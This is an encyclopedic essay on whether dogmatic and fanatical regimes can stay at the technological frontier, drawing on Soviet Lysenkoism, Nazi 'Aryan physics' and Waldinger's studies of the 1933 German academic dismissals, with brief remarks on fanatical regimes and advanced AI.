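# Whether dogmatic and fanatical regimes can stay at the technological frontier

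## The argument that fanaticism slows technology

Ideological fanatics are absolutely certain of a doctrine, divide people into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means in the struggle between the two. Fanatical movements have ruled several industrial states, including Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. Since the 1930s, sociologists, historians and scientists have argued over whether such states can stay at the technological frontier, the best capability that anyone has achieved in a field at a given time. Many expect them to fall behind, arguing that research needs people who are free to say that an accepted belief is wrong. More recently, people who worry about who will control advanced AI have also raised the question.

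The Soviet record doesn't fully support either answer. In August 1948 Stalin's government suppressed genetics in favor of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the concept of the gene. About a year later it tested its first atomic bomb, four years after the first American test. Biologists and physicists lived under the same ruler, secret police and official philosophy, so fanaticism by itself cannot explain why Soviet genetics collapsed while the bomb program succeeded.

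### What makes a regime fanatical

The three-part definition comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026). Each part is a matter of degree, and a person can have one without the others. The essay gives the example of a "Bayesian Nazi", who lacks the movement's absolute certainty and so might still change his mind.

The components of fanaticism can have opposite effects on technology. Dogmatism, the refusal to revise a belief whatever the evidence, damages judgment directly. A regime that hates an out-group loses the people it expels or kills, some of whom are scientists. But a readiness to use any means can help a weapons program, since it lets rulers deprive the civilian economy to fund it. Althaus and colleagues put North Korea's spending on its military and nuclear program at around 25% of GDP, and cite an estimate that full democracies spend about 40%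 less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes. A fanatical state might do worse research per dollar but still spend enough to build a nuclear weapon.

An authoritarian regime is a government without competitive elections or effective checks, and it may or may not be fanatical. Totalitarian rule goes further, adding complete ideological control and the elimination of almost all private life. These terms describe political systems, whereas fanaticism describes what the people in charge believe and want. Althaus and colleagues count only three states today as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, with about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its output. They do not count China. In their view the Communist Party long ago exchanged Mao's fanaticism for pragmatic technocracy, though it still enforces ideological conformity, and most of its members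 are probably careerists. (They cite a 2023 survey analysis in which 40% of party members believed in feng shui, hardly a Marxist position.)

A regime can be authoritarian without being fanatical, so China's technological rise is much better evidence about authoritarian rule than about fanaticism. The same is true of any statistic that sorts countries by how democratic they are.

### The epistemic penalty

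Althaus and colleagues argue that fanaticism carries a built-in "epistemic penalty," a loss of scientific and practical performance that comes from protecting a doctrine against evidence. The mechanism is easy to reconstruct. When an official belief is false, people whose results contradict it keep quiet or lose their posts to more loyal people. The rulers go on assigning money and labor as though the belief were true, and nobody reports the failures that would correct them. Meanwhile, a more open society drops the error and builds on the correction. On this account, the disadvantage compounds, and they suggest it may grow more severe as the world becomes more complex.

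The essay's examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward, which ended in one of the deadliest famines in history, and the German nuclear program, which the essay says failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Historians dispute that explanation. The essay also lists Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and the Islamic State's fight for Dabiq, a strategically worthless town where prophecy had placed its final battle. Those last two are errors of strategy, and governments without any fanatical doctrine have made comparable ones. Together the cases make it plausible that dogma harms a regime, but they don't show how great the harm is or how fast it grows.

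The essay also does not treat the penalty as decisive, because regimes have found two ways around it. The first is to allow empirical thinking in the fields that bring rulers power, which the essay calls "pragmatic compartmentalization". This creates protected enclaves, which are fields or institutions where a regime suspends its doctrine or its usual controls because it wants the results. The essay credits this practice with helping the Soviet Union remain a superpower for decades despite a very inefficient economy. It also observes that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were far from deluded about how to gain power. The second way is to steal technology from more open societies.

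Enclaves and theft both have limits that the essay leaves mostly implicit. A ruler who sets up an enclave has to know in advance which field deserves one, and his doctrine may keep him from seeing it. Stealing technology works only when somebody else is ahead.

Even where the evasions work, Althaus and colleagues expect "differential intellectual regress", in which a fanatical regime may maintain or even advance its technology while degrading moral reflection, collective decision-making and the institutions that make cooperation possible. If they are right, a regime's ability to build advanced weapons is poor evidence of its judgment about when to use them.

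The timing of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, matters because the authors believe that whoever controls it might be able to entrench their values permanently. If it is a long way off, the penalty has time to accumulate, and fanatics will probably be far behind when it arrives. If it comes soon, disadvantages that build slowly will matter little, and present position will matter a great deal. The authors are fairly reassured about present position. The leading AI companies are American, and it looks "next to impossible" to the authors for the most fanatical regimes to catch up. They point out that the Taliban routinely cut off the internet across large areas of Afghanistan to prevent immorality.

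The authors worry that a fanatical regime could take a shortcut to the frontier. A state with good hackers could steal a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, and the authors think AI companies are unprepared for the most capable attackers. A fanatical faction could also seize power in a leading country by coup and inherit its technology. And a regime can survive even if it trails badly. North Korea, whose GDP the essay puts at $30 billion, deters intervention with weapons that others invented. The authors therefore take seriously a future in which fanatics never win but permanently hold some small share of the world, or of space.

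### Merton, Polanyi and Bush on free criticism

The idea that science needs a particular kind of society is much older. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave its best-known statement in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), written with Nazi Germany in mind. It describes four norms that scientists consider binding. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality or religion of the person who makes it. "Communism", in a sense unrelated to the political movement, makes findings common property and so forbids secrecy. The other two norms are disinterestedness and organized skepticism.

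Merton argued from universalism that barring people from scientific careers for anything other than incompetence holds back knowledge. His account of organized skepticism explains why a state with a creed is likely to conflict with science. Scientists ask factual questions about every aspect of nature and society, including those on which other institutions already have settled, and often ritualized, attitudes. A fanatical party has more of these settled attitudes than most institutions, and more power to defend them.

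Merton's claim was narrower than his admirers sometimes suggest. He denied that science is confined to democracies, noting that two Medicis sponsored the Accademia del Cimento in Florence, Louis XIV's government founded the French Academy of Sciences, and Peter the Great set up the academy in St. Petersburg. He asked how much science a society achieves relative to what it could achieve, and assumed only provisionally that democracies do better. The question about fanaticism should be framed the same way. The Soviet bomb shows that Soviet physicists could build one, but not what the same people, with the same schools and budgets, would have done under a government that let them argue.

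In a footnote on the Soviet campaign of the late 1940s for a "national" science, Merton added that universal criteria settle rival claims to validity "sooner or later". How soon this happens matters a great deal to a regime in an arms race.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on Merton's norms. *Merton Redux*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reads them as a statement of how scientists should behave, not how they do, written in response to the dismantling of Germany's scientific institutions. Merton described how eminent scientists on both sides of the First World War disparaged enemy science out of patriotism. The Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the first atomic bombs, succeeded while operating in great secrecy. So a society can breach at least one of the norms for some years, in one field, and still achieve its goal.

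Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who left Germany in 1933 and later turned to philosophy, made a different argument, directed against central planning. Storer notes in his 1973 *Introduction* to Merton's collected papers that Polanyi brought into focus the idea of a scientific community that evolves its own norms and policies. Polanyi gave an early statement of this idea in "Self-Government of Science" (1942). In Moscow in 1935, the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin had told him that science pursued for its own sake would disappear under socialism because scientists would voluntarily turn to the problems of the Five-Year Plan.

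Polanyi gives his fullest answer in "The Republic of Science" (1962), where he compares research to assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers finish it fastest if they work in sight of one another, each watching for a piece that someone else's last move has made it possible to place. Nobody knows in advance where these openings will appear, so a director who assigned the moves would reduce the whole team to the speed of one mind. By this argument, central planning slows research under any government, however open-minded its planners are, and slows it most where nobody yet knows what the result will look like. A director with a large staff may do perfectly well where somebody has already published the result.

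Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run American military research during the Second World War, applied the argument to weapons in *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949). He argued that modern war depended on choosing well among technical proposals, and that dictatorships choose badly because subordinates who fear their superiors hide bad results, favorites run programs they do not understand, and no independent body can tell the leader that a weapon he favors is not worth building. Bush took much of his evidence from Germany's disorganized wartime research. His book appeared late in the year, within weeks of President Truman's announcement of the Soviet atomic test. A single test could not refute a claim about how dictatorships perform on average, but it gave readers reason to doubt the reassurance that many would have taken from the book.

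### Graham's objection from Russian history

In *What Have We Learned About Science and Technology from the Russian Experience?* (1998), Loren Graham, an American historian of Soviet science, compared science under Stalin with science after the Soviet collapse. He concluded that Russian science had withstood repression better than it withstood the loss of money, which fits poorly with the argument that fanaticism slows technology.

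During the 1930s and early 1940s, through the worst of the terror, several Soviet physicists did the work that later won them Nobel Prizes. Lev Landau spent a year in prison in 1938 and 1939 and published his theory of superfluid helium in 1941. Storer records that Boris Hessen, director of the Moscow Institute of Physics, gave a celebrated paper in London in 1931 and disappeared from view soon afterward. Soviet physics survived such losses. In the 1990s Russian scientists could publish, travel and criticize more or less as they liked, but the state could no longer pay them, and large numbers emigrated or left research.

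Graham's comparison is strong evidence against the simple view that science dies without liberty. It is weaker as a measure of the epistemic penalty. Scientists under Stalin had money but no freedom, and by the 1990s Russian scientists were free but had hardly any funding. To know how much repression held science back, one would need a group with both. The comparison also works best for physics. In genetics, which the Soviet state suppressed in 1948, no amount of funding would have saved a laboratory.

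### Discovering, reproducing and using

Part of the disagreement disappears once the regime's goal is specified. A regime trying to discover something first does not know whether a solution exists. One trying to reproduce a discovery is pursuing a result that others have shown to be possible, and it often knows something about how they reached it. To use a technology safely and widely, a regime has to get it into factories, farms, hospitals and army units, and find out quickly when it goes wrong.

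Polanyi's argument is mainly about discovery, and so is most of Merton's. The Soviet bomb of 1949 was a reproduction, so it is weaker evidence against them than it first seems. The German V-2 is stronger evidence, because nobody had built a large ballistic missile before. Putting discoveries to use is a separate matter. Graham's later book *Lonely Ideas* (2013) describes Russia as a country where inventors were often early but industry seldom profited from their work. Two Soviet physicists shared the 1964 Nobel Prize for the work that led to the laser, yet Russia never became an important seller of lasers.

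Althaus and colleagues describe two ways for a regime to evade this problem, theft and enclaves, which help with some of these tasks more than others. Theft helps a regime reproduce existing technology but cannot produce a discovery that nobody has made. An enclave can help with both. Neither does much for wide and safe use, which depends on thousands of ordinary managers and operators outside the enclave who still live under the doctrine and have reasons to hide bad news.

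Reproduction can be measured by the lag, the time between when anyone first achieves a capability and when the regime does. For the atomic bomb, the Soviet lag ran from July 1945 to August 1949. A penalty that compounds lengthens the lag for as long as it lasts. Suppose that capability at the frontier grows at a steady rate *g*, and that a regime starting from the same point grows at *g* − *p*, where *p* is the penalty. After *t* years, the regime is where the frontier was (*p*/*g*) × *t* years earlier. If the penalty takes away a fifth of the growth rate, the regime is ten years behind after fifty years.

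If the regime also copies every frontier achievement after a four-year delay, its lag reaches four years after two decades and then stops growing, however dogmatic its rulers are. The penalty therefore keeps growing only where copying fails. Much of the dispute is about how often copying fails and how long the delay is.

Lag is an imperfect measure. It misses discoveries that were never made because the people who would have made them were in prison. It ends as soon as a country has a single test device, even if the country is far from having a full arsenal. Poverty, war damage and sanctions also lengthen it, so a long lag is evidence of an epistemic penalty only when compared with the lag of a country with similar means.

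The importance of a lag also varies with the technology. The Soviet Union got atomic weapons four years after the United States, and the American monopoly ended without a war between them. In AI, Althaus and colleagues cite an estimate that China was about two years behind the United States in mid-2024, and they add that the gap seems to have narrowed since. By late 2026, the best Chinese models with downloadable weights trailed by some months. A lag of months could be trivial or decisive, depending on how quickly the leader could turn better AI into an advantage that no follower can copy.

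## When doctrine overrules findings: Soviet genetics and Aryan physics

In both Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, a group of scientists asked the state to settle a scientific dispute in their favor. Lysenko and his followers succeeded when the state banned genetics in 1948, and geneticists did not fully recover their field until after 1964. In Germany, the physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark tried to drive relativity and much of quantum theory out of the universities but failed, even though the Nazi regime was no less fanatical than Stalin's. Both men had Nobel Prizes and had supported Hitler long before he took power in 1933, when Lysenko was still a provincial agronomist with no comparable scientific or political standing.

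### Vernalization and the promise of quick results

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a period of cold to flower. If they moisten and chill the seeds first, they can sow them in spring and still get a crop that year. Lysenko published on this technique in 1928 and called it vernalization. The effect was real, but American, Russian and German researchers had already studied it without finding that it raised yields (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). The technique appealed to officials because winter cold had just ruined millions of hectares of Ukrainian wheat.

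Lysenko's early experiments were scientifically respectable. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, praised them at an international congress in 1932. He hoped to use the method to make plants from different parts of the world flower at the same time so that he could cross them. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go* (2005), a review of the historian Nils Roll-Hansen's book on Lysenko, stresses that Lysenko turned against mainstream biology only later, when he already had political support. The party was therefore backing a promising farm technique when it first supported him, rather than choosing between genetics and its rival.

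The evidence that vernalization helped farmers was weak. In November 1929 several specialists called it promising in an agricultural newspaper but advised thorough testing before anyone used it widely. The government ignored them and in 1931 ordered the immediate introduction of vernalization. Lysenko claimed that it raised wheat yields by about 15%, relying on questionnaires that farms had filled in. Without untreated plots for comparison, nobody could tell whether a higher yield came from the treatment, good soil or a wet spring. Farm managers also had a strong incentive to report that a state campaign was working. Lysenko rejected statistics as well. *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair* (Flores, 2021) describes a 1937 experiment in which Lysenko claimed to have turned a winter wheat into a spring wheat, using only two plants, one of which died.

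Lysenko prospered because forced collectivization had wrecked Soviet agriculture. In August 1931 the leadership demanded new crop varieties in four or five years instead of the usual ten to twelve. According to the exiled Soviet biologist Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*, Vavilov and most geneticists thought the targets impossible. Lysenko said he could breed a variety in two or three years. An honest plant breeder could not compete with that offer, because it would take years to show that it was empty. After the famine of 1932–33, in which about six million people died, the agriculture commissar told Vavilov to give Lysenko whatever help he needed.

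By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious, and it sometimes reduced germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, and in a speech that year he described the dispute in biology as a form of class struggle. Stalin, who was in the audience, called out, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko." After that, a bad harvest could count as evidence of sabotage. With the help of Isaak Prezent, a party philosopher, Lysenko also built a general theory around his techniques. He named it "Michurinist biology" after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had recently died. It replaced genes with the idea that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings, known as Lamarckism.

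### Vavilov's arrest and Stalin's editing

The state shot 12 of the 52 members of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences between 1936 and 1938. Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. In 1939, he and Prezent complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements. Borinskaya and colleagues treat this complaint as the trigger for Vavilov's arrest.

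Medvedev recounts that in July 1940 the agriculture commissar sent Vavilov to collect plants in western Ukraine, and that as soon as he had left Leningrad, the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, asked Molotov for permission to arrest him. Officers arrested him in the countryside in August, with almost no witnesses. Neither Stalin nor Lysenko signed any of the papers, which Medvedev thinks was deliberate. A court sentenced Vavilov to death and then commuted the sentence to twenty years, but he starved to death in prison in January 1943.

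Biologists went on teaching genetics after his death, and criticized Lysenko in print, until 1948, when Lysenko nearly lost the dispute. In April of that year Yuri Zhdanov, the young chemist who headed the science section of the party's Central Committee, attacked him in a lecture to party officials. Lysenko complained to Stalin and then offered to resign. Stalin sided with him, told the Politburo that there was no room in the party for personal opinions, and decided that Lysenko would give the main report at a meeting of the agricultural academy.

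Stalin went through all 49 pages of the draft and cut a section that described bourgeois biology as false at its foundations. Beside the claim that all science depends on class he wrote, "Ha, ha, ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?" He replaced "bourgeois" with "idealist" or "reactionary" and removed the word "Soviet" from the title. But he also added a passage saying that the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than their opponents. Stalin was willing to support Lysenko's biology without the Marxist argument for it.

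About 700 people attended the session, which ran from July 31 to August 7, 1948. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined his report and approved it. According to Medvedev, the committee had done neither, and Stalin had told Lysenko to make the claim. Three of the eight recanted at once. The others followed, except for the geneticist Joseph Rapoport, whom the party expelled.

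### Whether Marxism or the Cold War decided it

The historian Nikolai Krementsov gives the Cold War at least as much weight in the Lysenko affair as Marxist doctrine, the common explanation. *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) describes how Soviet geneticists had used the wartime alliance. In 1945 the plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko, and their criticism impressed Soviet officials. When Soviet foreign policy turned from cooperation to confrontation in the summer of 1947, these foreign ties became a liability, and Lysenko used them to discredit Zhebrak and others.

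This account explains why the ban came in 1948 and not in 1936 or 1939, when the two camps debated publicly at length without a final result. Marxism was available on all three occasions, and both sides used it. The geneticists argued that genes were material and therefore consistent with materialism, while Lysenko called genetics idealist. In 1939 party philosophers rebuked Lysenko for abusing his position but accepted much of his criticism of genetics. Siegelbaum's *Lysenkoism in Biology* counts five academic disputes that the party settled between 1947 and 1951, and notes that the experts could not tell beforehand which faction would win. They could have predicted the winner if doctrine had dictated the answer.

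The Cold War cannot be the whole explanation either. Stalin had expressed Lamarckian views as early as 1906, and he toned down the anti-Western language in Lysenko's speech, which would be odd if he were using biology mainly to attack the West. Medvedev argues more convincingly that Stalin believed in Lamarckian inheritance. Stalin kept greenhouses at his country houses, grew lemons near Moscow and made visitors praise them. Probably the Cold War removed the geneticists' protection, and Stalin's own convictions led him to back Lysenko. The dogma that mattered was Stalin's personal view of heredity, which the official philosophy could be used to justify afterwards.

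### What the Soviet Union lost

On August 23, 1948, the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Michurinist biology. Lysenko's supporters took over the biology faculties, and officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains of mutant organisms. A commission of the Soviet Academy of Sciences later found that 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs that autumn. The commission's head put the total number of people dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions at several thousand. The figure of "more than 3,000" biologists in popular accounts usually combines those who were fired with those who were imprisoned.

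The number of deaths is harder to give. At Vavilov's plant institute alone, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and twelve more survived long terms in prison or exile. But the terror also killed people on Lysenko's side. Flores notes, following the historian David Joravsky, that none of Lysenko's three mentors survived it. Some of the geneticists would have died even if Lysenko had stayed in Azerbaijan, where he began his career.

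Estimates of the time lost depend on what one counts. The outright ban lasted about sixteen years, ignoring the exceptions that appeared after 1955. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov say Lysenko dominated biology and agriculture for nearly thirty years, and some popular writers say he set Soviet genetics back by half a century. That last figure seems high, but the field had not fully recovered by 1964, because Lysenko's supporters went on running agricultural colleges and training students. Soviet biologists also missed the years when their subject changed fastest, after James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

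The damage spread to neighboring fields. In 1950 the academies held sessions on physiology, cell biology and microbiology. Speakers there praised Olga Lepeshinskaya, who claimed to have watched cells form from unstructured "vital substance", and Gevork Boshyan, who claimed to have turned viruses into bacteria.

Control was never complete, however. The wheat breeder Pavel Lukyanenko told the 1948 session that he worked by Michurin's principles, but he continued to breed high-yielding wheat by Nikolai Vavilov's. Nikolai's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences, wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful", but he publicly endorsed Lysenko. In return, he was allowed to handle the purge of the academy's institutes himself, and they lost fewer people than the universities did.

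### The claim that Lysenko caused famine

The dates make it very unlikely that Lysenko caused mass starvation in the Soviet Union, though popular accounts often blame him for famine. *Trofim Lysenko* (Gillham, 2025), for example, states that his theories led to "widespread famine".

The great famine came in 1932–33, when vernalization had barely begun. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the hunger of the early 1930s to collectivization, grain seizures, and drought. According to Huxley's *Revelations in Science*, a popular article, vernalized crops covered 2.1 million hectares in 1935 and 14 million in 1940, out of a total of about 105 million. Even if the treatment had cut yields by a tenth on all 14 million hectares in 1940, the national harvest would have fallen by a little over 1%.

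A second famine killed about two million people after the war. By then, Flores reports, local officials had been quietly dropping vernalization for years. Both famines helped Lysenko more than he contributed to them, because Stalin needed a quick remedy and someone to blame. The case for blaming Lysenko is stronger in China, where Mao's government made peasants plant crops very close together during the Great Leap Forward. Lysenko had taught that plants of the same species do not compete. Even there, the state's seizure of grain killed far more people than planting methods did.

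The more likely harm to Soviet agriculture was slower improvement. By 1948, varieties bred by geneticists already grew on millions of hectares. Nobody knows how much more grain the country would have harvested by 1964 if the geneticists' laboratories had stayed open, and Lukyanenko's success makes the difference harder to estimate.

### How Lysenko lost power

Lysenko's position weakened while Stalin was still alive. Prezent lost his posts in 1951, and in 1952 a botanical journal printed criticism of Lysenko with Stalin's permission. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) describes harsh criticism within the Central Committee in the same years, as part of a wider official shift toward judging science by whether it was true. Lysenko recovered because Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted miraculous gains from agriculture.

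In October 1955 some 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's control of biology. Three biologists wrote this Letter of Three Hundred, but its influence came from the physicists who signed it, including Lev Landau, Igor Tamm, and the nuclear weapons designers Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich. Khrushchev reportedly called it outrageous. Lysenko nevertheless resigned as president of the agricultural academy in 1956, and over the next year physics institutes opened laboratories for genetics. These protected enclaves were unusual because physicists had set them up and Khrushchev disliked the research. Lysenko stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. He lost his political backing only when the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and he lost his institute a few months later.

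### Lenard, Stark and "Jewish physics"

The German movement called itself *Deutsche Physik* ("German physics"), and historians also call it Aryan physics. Its leaders were Philipp Lenard, who won the Nobel Prize in 1905 for work on cathode rays, and Johannes Stark, who won it in 1919 for showing that an electric field splits the spectral lines that atoms emit. Both were skilled experimenters who resented the growing prestige of mathematical theory, and both were antisemites.

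Their objections to relativity were scientific at first. Nineteenth-century physicists had supposed that light travels through a medium called the ether, as sound travels through air. Einstein's 1905 theory did without an ether and made the time between two events depend on the observer's motion. Lenard thought this defied common sense and wanted a mechanism that one could picture. Quantum mechanics, which Werner Heisenberg and others developed in the 1920s, was open to the same objection, because it gives up definite paths for electrons inside the atom and predicts only the probabilities of experimental results. Stark had supported some early quantum ideas, but he dismissed the new theory as formalism.

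Many respectable physicists of their generation had similar doubts, but Lenard and Stark added a racial explanation, claiming that abstract theory was a product of the Jewish mind, while "Aryan" scientists observed nature patiently. Lenard opened his textbook *Deutsche Physik* (1936) by asserting that science, like everything else people create, depends on race. This is the opposite of Merton's universalism. The racial explanation also let Lenard keep, for instance, the equivalence of mass and energy by crediting it to Friedrich Hasenöhrl, an Austrian who had died in the First World War.

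### Gains, the attack on Heisenberg and decline

Stark seemed to have won in 1933. The new government made him president of the national physical standards institute and, soon afterwards, head of the main research funding agency. But when he told a physics conference that September that his institute would direct the whole field, he met open resistance. Hoffmann and Walker (2004), in *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism*, describe how Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate, had just given a talk about Galileo and the Church that drew an obvious parallel with the present. The Physical Society chose an industrial physicist as its president instead of Stark, and Laue kept Stark out of the Prussian Academy without being punished for it. Stark also quarreled with powerful Nazis, lost the funding agency in 1936 and had to retire from the institute in 1939.

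The movement could still hurt people. In July 1937 the SS newspaper *Das Schwarze Korps* attacked Heisenberg, who was not Jewish, as a "white Jew" because he taught Einstein's physics. He was then the favorite to succeed his old teacher Arnold Sommerfeld in Munich. Heisenberg wrote an appeal to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and his mother passed the letter to Himmler's mother, whom she knew. The SS investigated him for about a year.

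Ludwig Prandtl, Germany's leading expert on aerodynamics, also wrote to Himmler. Prandtl conceded a great deal, using crude antisemitic language about some Jewish researchers, but insisted that Einstein was a first-class physicist and that nobody could remove his discoveries without destroying what others had built on them. On July 21, 1938, Himmler wrote to Heisenberg that he disapproved of the attack and had forbidden any further ones. He advised Heisenberg to keep physical results separate from the politics of the physicists behind them. The same day, Himmler wrote to his deputy Reinhard Heydrich that Germany must not lose Heisenberg, who could train a new generation.

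Although Himmler protected Heisenberg, the Munich chair went in 1939 to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer with no record in theoretical physics, and one of Germany's best schools of theory collapsed. This was the movement's greatest success in appointments, and it provoked a reaction. On November 15, 1940, Wolfgang Finkelnburg, a physicist and party member, brought the two sides together for a debate in Munich. They agreed in writing that theoretical physics was a necessary part of physics, that experiments supported special relativity, and that quantum mechanics was the only available description of atomic processes. In return, the theorists accepted that physicists should look for a deeper understanding behind the formulas. Müller and an ally, the astronomer Bruno Thüring, left before the end.

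In 1942 Carl Ramsauer, who led the Physical Society and worked for the electrical company AEG, sent the education minister a memorandum really intended for the armed forces and the armaments ministry. He warned that German physics had fallen behind American physics, partly because Germany had neglected theory. Ramsauer was lobbying for money, so his memorandum is weak evidence of how far behind Germany was, though it is better evidence of which arguments worked. That year Heisenberg received a professorship in Berlin, and Aryan physics no longer had much influence.

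Hoffmann and Walker warn against the heroic version of this story, which German physicists told after 1945 to make themselves look like resisters. Several party members who had no interest in Aryan physics pushed the Physical Society closer to the regime. The theorists won by offering to serve the Nazi state, and they agreed to teach Einstein's results without defending Einstein. By then the regime had driven him and many other Jewish physicists out.

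### Why one doctrine captured its field

Patronage explains most of the difference. Stalin cared about heredity, had views on it, and could overrule the whole party apparatus, as he did in 1948. Hitler took little interest in theoretical physics, and rival Nazi leaders built their own power bases, so a physicist who failed to win support from the education ministry could try the SS or the air force. Soviet geneticists had allies in the Central Committee, but they could appeal to no one against Stalin. Doctrine may therefore be harder to impose on science in a fanatical regime with quarreling factions than in one with a single unchallenged ruler.

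Lysenko also promised more food, whereas Lenard and Stark could offer the German army no practical benefit and wanted to purge people it might need.

Although every harvest tests a farming method, failed harvests did not quickly expose Lysenko, because a believer could blame the weather, the soil or sabotage. In December 1946 Stalin gave him seeds of his favorite wheat, a variety with large, branching ears. The next year it yielded 500 kilograms per hectare at Odessa, half the regional average, and frost destroyed the crop at Omsk. Stalin heard of these results within a single season. Medvedev reports that when Lysenko admitted them, Stalin told him he had planted the wheat in the wrong places and should try somewhere sunnier or wetter. Lysenko went on to promise at least 10,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat gave 700 or 800.

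Local officials had no such attachment. They had to fill grain quotas, so they went back to methods that worked, and farming practice recovered well before science did. A country can stop using a false theory while still punishing the scientists who reject it, and in that case the doctrine mainly holds back future discoveries.

The needs of the army and industry mattered too, but need alone did not protect a field. Stalin needed food at least as badly as Hitler needed aircraft, and his desperation made Lysenko's promises more attractive. The army and the companies that relied on physics in Germany had power of their own, and military leaders listened to Prandtl and Ramsauer, who could tell good theory from bad. Soviet collective farmers knew that vernalization was a waste of labor, but they could not safely say so to anyone with power. Soviet geneticists finally found strong allies in 1955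 among the designers of nuclear weapons.

Two cases can't show how much each of these conditions mattered, and the German movement also had less time. Nazi rule lasted twelve years. In 1940, twelve years after Lysenko's paper on vernalization, the Soviet secret police had just arrested Vavilov, but his colleagues were still teaching genetics, which was not banned until 1948.

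## Losing scientists: dismissal, flight and isolation

Lenard and Stark never took over German physics, but by the time their opponents defeated them, the Nazi government had already removed many of the people who understood modern physics best. It removed them under an employment law that applied regardless of their research. The regime's hatred of an out-group caused this damage, which would have happened even if every Nazi official had accepted relativity.

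### The law of April 1933

On April 7, 1933, a little over two months after Hitler took power, his government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most German professors were civil servants, so it applied to them. The law forced out Communists, others the government considered politically unreliable, and anyone "not of Aryan descent", which in practice meant anyone with a Jewish grandparent. It initially spared people who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The Reich citizenship laws ended these exemptions in 1935, and the dismissals reached Austria after Germany annexed it in 1938. James Franck and Fritz Haber, both Nobel laureates, could have stayed in 1933 but left anyway.

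In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012), the economist Fabian Waldinger counted the physicists, chemists and mathematicians dismissed from German and Austrian universities and calculated how much they had contributed to their fields' leading journals between 1928 and 1932.

| Field | Share of scientists dismissed, 1933–40 | Their share of papers | Their share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
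| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

The dismissed scientists included eleven current or future Nobel laureates, among them Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. Losses varied widely between universities. Göttingen lost 10 of its 16 mathematicians and 8 of its 20 physicists, while Heidelberg lost 3 of its 5 mathematicians and no physicists.

### Scientists compared with buildings

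Waldinger used this unevenness to estimate what the dismissals cost. He followed 105 departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980 and compared those that lost people with those that did not. The two groups had kept pace with each other before 1933, so the gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the dismissals. He then did the same with Allied bombing, which wrecked some departments and missed others largely by chance. (In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination.)

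In the published version of the study, Waldinger (2016) reports that when a department lost 10% of its scientists, about one person in an average department, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The standard deviation measures how much output varies among departments in the same subject. If output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile.

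Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Universities could replace laboratories with money and labor, and some required students to do up to 1,000 hours of reconstruction work.

Losing a scientist in the top 5% of the field lowered a department's research output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, several times the average loss, because eminent scientists attract other good ones. The mathematician David Hilbert helped bring Born to Göttingen, and Born then used his influence to hire Franck. After 1933 nobody could continue that chain of appointments. By 1980, departments that had lost people had returned to full size but were still hiring weaker scientists.

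Waldinger estimates that between 1933 and 1980 the affected departments published about a third fewer papers in leading journals because of the dismissals, while bombed departments published about 6% fewer because of the bombing. But these figures come from comparing German and Austrian departments with one another, so the national loss may have been smaller. If a gifted young physicist avoided Göttingen and went to Munich instead, the gap between the two departments would widen without any loss to the country. Waldinger also cautions that science now relies much more on expensive equipment, so recovering from the loss of a facility could be harder today.

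### Students and colleagues who stayed

Students suffered when their teachers left. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsion of mathematics professors to measure how much doctoral students gain from a good faculty. Raising faculty quality by one standard deviation increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. The students of highly cited professors lost the most. German universities often hired their own former students, so a poorly trained cohort could become the next generation of teachers.

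Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed scientists at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that established scientists in departments badly hit by dismissals became less productive than those elsewhere. The result held even when he looked only at colleagues in the same specialty. Losing a co-author, however, reduced an average scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry if the two had published together within the previous four years. Many co-authors worked at different universities, so this damage also reached departments that had dismissed nobody.

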